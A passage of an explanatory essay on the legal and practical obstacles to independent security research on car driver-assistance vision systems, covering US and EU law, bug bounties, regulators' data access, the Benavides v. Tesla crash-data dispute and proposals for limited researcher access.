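In the United States, section 1201 of the copyright law prohibits bypassing technical locks on software, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. The current ones are in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems*, a rule from October 2024. A researcher may bypass locks on a device she has lawfully acquired, or with the permission of the system's owner or operator, if her only purpose is to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. She must work in a setting designed to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make such devices safer or more secure.

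A car that the researcher owns clearly qualifies. A rented car is a doubtful case, and few rental companies are likely to let a customer take its computer apart. Studying the system's internals will therefore usually require buying a car, or at least its computer.

Studying how a car normally stores signs can also raise a legal problem, because it may not count as research into a vulnerability, as a study of why a patch hides a stop sign would. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Copyright Office refused in 2024 to add an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems. A separate exemption lets vehicle owners and lessees, or people acting for them, access and share operational data from their vehicles, which could help a researcher who needs recorded data rather than the program.

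The U.S. Copyright Office is reviewing the exemptions again. In October 2026, it announced that it intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The final decision is still to come, but the security exemption looks likely to be renewed, which would extend it until October 2030.

An exemption doesn't stop copyright holders from threatening researchers. Blaze and Bellovin (2026) report in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* that copyright holders have threatened one of them with legal action over research on voting systems, and that they know of software companies that have threatened journalists who report on such research. Their examples don't concern cars, but a university's lawyers may be just as cautious about a carmaker.

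The exemption also applies only to copyright law. According to Tucker Law's *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway*, a law firm's guide, it does not excuse breach of contract, unauthorised access or theft of trade secrets. It covers bypassing a lock but not distributing tools for doing so. A second team that wants to check a result may therefore have to work out for itself how to bypass the lock.

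Unauthorised access to computers is also a federal crime in the US. In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research, which it defined in nearly the same words as the copyright exemption. This policy lowers the risk of prosecution, but the department can change it, and it does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing.

The European Union has no single exemption for security research. Its 2009 Software Directive lets lawful users observe and test a program while running it, and a contract can't take this right away. The directive is stricter about translating the program back into readable code, which it allows mainly to make other software work with the program. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lawful buyer may also do this to correct errors. Neither permission clearly covers a study that only looks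 for weaknesses.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 is more favourable to researchers because it treats taking apart and testing a lawfully acquired product as a legitimate way to discover how it works, unless the researcher has agreed not to do so. Criminal law varies between countries. The NIS 2 Directive of 2022 requires every member state to appoint a body that coordinates reports of vulnerabilities, but only encourages member states to protect researchers from prosecution. Belgium introduced such protection in 2023 for researchers who follow its reporting rules.

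Driving a car past a printed sign on private ground raises few of these legal questions, because the tester doesn't bypass any lock. The law therefore gives researchers another reason to test from outside the car, even though they learn less that way.

### Do bug bounties cover altered signs?

Many manufacturers have a channel for reporting security flaws, and some pay rewards called bug bounties. Tesla paid up to $15,000 at the time of Keen Lab's report, according to FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, but the report earned no reward. Tesla said that before receiving the report, it had already fixed the flaw that let outsiders control the steering, and that the other findings all depended on someone artificially altering the car's surroundings.

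Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called the research "solid work", the South China Morning Post reported. But Tesla considered the false lane "not a real-world concern" because a driver can always take over and should be ready to. Six years later, in 2025, Tesla gave Feldman and colleagues a similar reply about flashing emergency lights. These replies don't show much about how other manufacturers would respond.

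There are practical reasons for leaving out such attacks. An innovation consultant quoted by FreightWaves compared the stickers to a booby trap and argued that it would be hard to draw the line. A company can usually repair a software flaw once and check that the repair works, but a neural network may be vulnerable to any number of adversarial patches, and a programme that paid for each one might have to keep paying indefinitely.

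A manufacturer could avoid this by paying only for more general weaknesses. It might require an attack to work in at least nine of ten runs, on two cars with current software and with several patterns, while both cars still recognise unaltered signs. The patches that made C2 miss stop signs would not yet meet this standard, because the team made only three runs with each. A few more hours of testing could show whether they do.

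The strength of the argument that the driver can take over also depends on the function. It is quite strong for a wrong speed limit icon, which a driver can compare with the road, but weaker for a car that steers towards oncoming traffic, because the driver may have only a second or two to notice.

Reporting a problem gives a company the chance to fix it, even if the company doesn't pay for the report. But the researcher may receive no details of the repair, and the public may also learn less, as in the four-car test, which masked the cars' names. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires makers of many digital products to handle reports of vulnerabilities, but it excludes cars because they have their own approval rules.

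### What regulators receive

Carmakers have to give regulators information that academics cannot demand. The table compares two United Nations regulations, a US reporting order and the EU's law on data from connected products. The EU and many other countries apply the UN regulations, but the United States does not.

| Rule | What the company must provide | Who receives it | What an academic can see |
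|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity | Evidence of risk assessments and tests, and a report at least once a year on attacks it has detected | The approval authority or its testing organisation | That the car has approval, but not the evidence |
| UN Regulation 171, on systems that steer and control speed while the driver stays responsible | Safety documentation, test results and reports on safety problems in use | The approval authority or its testing organisation | Little more than the approval and the information for drivers |
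| US crash-reporting order (2021, amended in 2025) | Reports on certain serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was active shortly before the impact | NHTSA | A public data file, in which companies can have the software version and the description of the crash withheld |
| EU Data Act, in application since September 2025 | Raw and lightly processed data from the car that the company can readily obtain | The car's user, who can pass it on | Whatever a user shares, but probably not detections or confidence scores |

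Regulators don't see everything either, because Regulation 155 says a manufacturer may keep the more detailed material as long as inspectors can examine it. The regulation's examples of threats mostly concern networks, updates and data, so a company could assess its car thoroughly without testing how it responds to a stop sign with an adversarial patch on it. An approval is evidence that the company has a process for dealing with attacks, but it doesn't show that the car's camera resists a particular attack.

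The US order only requires reports of crashes, so the data doesn't include a wrong icon that didn't lead to one. Both the order and Regulation 171 apply to systems that control the car, which excludes functions that only display signs. The public US file can help researchers find patterns in crashes, but it doesn't give the software version, so they can't tell whether an update made a difference.

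The Data Act comes closest to giving outsiders a right to data. A researcher can request the data from her own car, and other owners can send her theirs. But the Act doesn't cover information that a company infers from the raw data through further processing, which probably includes the list of detected signs. It also doesn't require the company to store data it would otherwise discard. The company can demand safeguards for trade secrets and, in exceptional cases, refuse the request. Requesting the stored images of a patched sign would test how far the right extends.

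### How long it took to obtain one crash record

People who sue a manufacturer have stronger rights than a researcher, because a court can order the company to hand over evidence. Getting that evidence can still be difficult, as *Benavides v. Tesla* shows. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot when he drove a Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending down to look for his phone (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked vehicle, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

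The Tesla in this case had recorded much of what outside testers can't see. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) explains that after a crash, the car's computer normally packages its data into a "snapshot" and sends it to Tesla. The company can use the snapshot to make a video of what the system detected and how it planned to drive.

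| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | The car sends the snapshot to Tesla after the crash |
| May 2023 | The plaintiffs begin to request crash data and the video |
| March and May 2024 | The court holds two hearings on the missing data, and Tesla maintains that it has handed over everything it has |
| August 2024 | The plaintiffs obtain the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol |
| October 2024 | Both sides inspect the computers, and the plaintiffs' experts then recover the complete snapshot |
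| April 2025 | The court rules on the plaintiffs' request to penalise Tesla |

The plaintiffs received the full record about 17 months after they first asked for it and five and a half years after the crash. Tesla had given them the forward-facing video and some log data but told them it had never received the snapshot, although the recovered data showed that it had.

*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes how much depended on luck. The car had marked its own copy of the snapshot for deletion, as Teslas routinely do once Tesla has received the data. The police happened to have kept the computers. The plaintiffs also found a hacker, known online as greentheonly, who had studied such computers for years. He objected when Tesla proposed switching the unit on, because its automatic processes could have destroyed the data. He believes he could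 not recover the data from a similar crash today, because Tesla has tightened its controls.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the evidence, while Tesla called its failure to produce it a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. Thadani and Siddiqui report that Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence of intent, but ordered Tesla to pay what it had cost the plaintiffs to retrieve the data. They also cite testimony that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the copy in the company's central database. According to the court's order, however, the snapshot had been on Tesla's servers all along.

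In the recovered video, the car detected a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. At 62 mph, it would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs also claimed that the radar had detected the parked vehicle from over 350 feet, which would have left 3.8 seconds. If so, the radar detected the vehicle about two seconds before the camera software did, a difference that nobody watching from the roadside could have measured.

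The data did not settle who was at fault, because internal data can show what a system detected but not what it should have done. Tesla's lawyer argued that the video showed how much time an attentive driver would have had. The plaintiffs argued that it showed the car planning a path straight through the parked vehicle without warning the driver that the road was ending.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported in November that Tesla was asking an appeals court to overturn the verdict and blamed the driver's recklessness, so the outcome may still change.

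### Should the systems stay closed?

Manufacturers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A trained network is valuable, and a competitor with a copy could save years of work. Kühnapfel and colleagues accept that attacks like theirs threaten Tesla's intellectual property, especially the weights. Safety is another reason. Keen Lab's team could steer the car with a gamepad after taking control of its computer, and someone who modifies such software badly could accidentally injure other people. Privacy also matters, because camera recordings show people who never agreed to take part in research.

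Some evidence also supports the concern about misuse, since inside access makes attacks easier to develop. Keen Lab could try altered images far faster than a team with printed signs could, and designing the dirty road patch required openpilot's gradients.

Researchers answer that secrecy leaves the flaws in place. An attacker can put stickers on a road without breaking into a Tesla, and Wang and colleagues found C2's weakness without knowing anything about its software. Secrecy may hinder the people checking a system more than the people attacking it, because an attacker can use a patch without knowing why it works, while someone repairing the weakness needs to know.

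Both sides are partly right, because they often mean different information. The case for secrecy is strongest for the network's weights and training data, which are valuable to competitors and would help an attacker most. It is much weaker for a record of when a car detected a sign on a test track. Such a record would reveal little about how the network works, but researchers could use it to tell whether a failed attack never hid the sign or hid it for all but one second.

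### What limited access could look like

Access doesn't have to mean publishing everything. Manufacturers could offer several more limited forms, and some already exist for other purposes.

| Proposal | What researchers would gain | What would still be missing | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered research car | Some legal protection, and help if the software stops working | A way into the system | Yes. Tesla has offered it to approved researchers since 2018 |
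| Test interface | Detections, scores and stored signs for each run | The ability to change the software | Manufacturers have similar tools, but apparently none offers them to academics for cars on sale |
| Supervised laboratory | Trials of a defence inside the real system | Freedom from the manufacturer's control | For official approval tests, but apparently not for independent research on attacks |
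| Shared fleet | More models, and repeat tests on the same cars | Any view of the software | Partly. A consortium led by MIT records how people drive cars with driver assistance, but does not test attacks |

A test interface would let researchers answer the most questions while manufacturers disclosed the least, and much of the technology is already in the cars. Tencent Keen Security Lab found recording points in many parts of the 2018 software, along with a function that saved copies of camera images for diagnosis. The snapshot in the Florida case came from the same kind of function. A manufacturer could let a registered car save this data on a test track and remove everything except the detected signs, their scores and the times.

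The scores could help an attacker improve a patch, but the manufacturer could limit this by releasing the data a day after each test. The delay would make an automated search useless, because it needs thousands of quick results. A researcher who wants to know at what distance C3 detects a patched sign needs only about 20 runs and could wait a day for the data.

A delay wouldn't help researchers test a defence, because they have to install the defence on the system. A supervised laboratory would be better. The manufacturer could install the researcher's filter on its own test computer, run recorded images with and without it, and return the results without revealing the model. The researcher would have to trust that the company ran the right software version, unless an independent testing organisation did the work. Such organisations already examine confidential material for approval authorities,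 so manufacturers have some experience of showing it to outsiders.

The right to publish would matter as much as the equipment. If a company can block an unfavourable paper, readers will see only the defences that worked and the attacks that failed. A fixed period for repairs, after which the researchers may publish whatever they found, would prevent this. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request internal data from very large online platforms. No comparable right exists for cars, but the Act provides a legal model for access that does not depend on a company's goodwill.

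A shared fleet would need the least cooperation. Several universities could buy 10 or 20 used cars, record their software versions, and lend them to one another. If a model allows its owner to postpone updates, the group could keep one car on the old version and update another. Researchers wouldn't learn why a patch works, but a second team could then test it on the same car.
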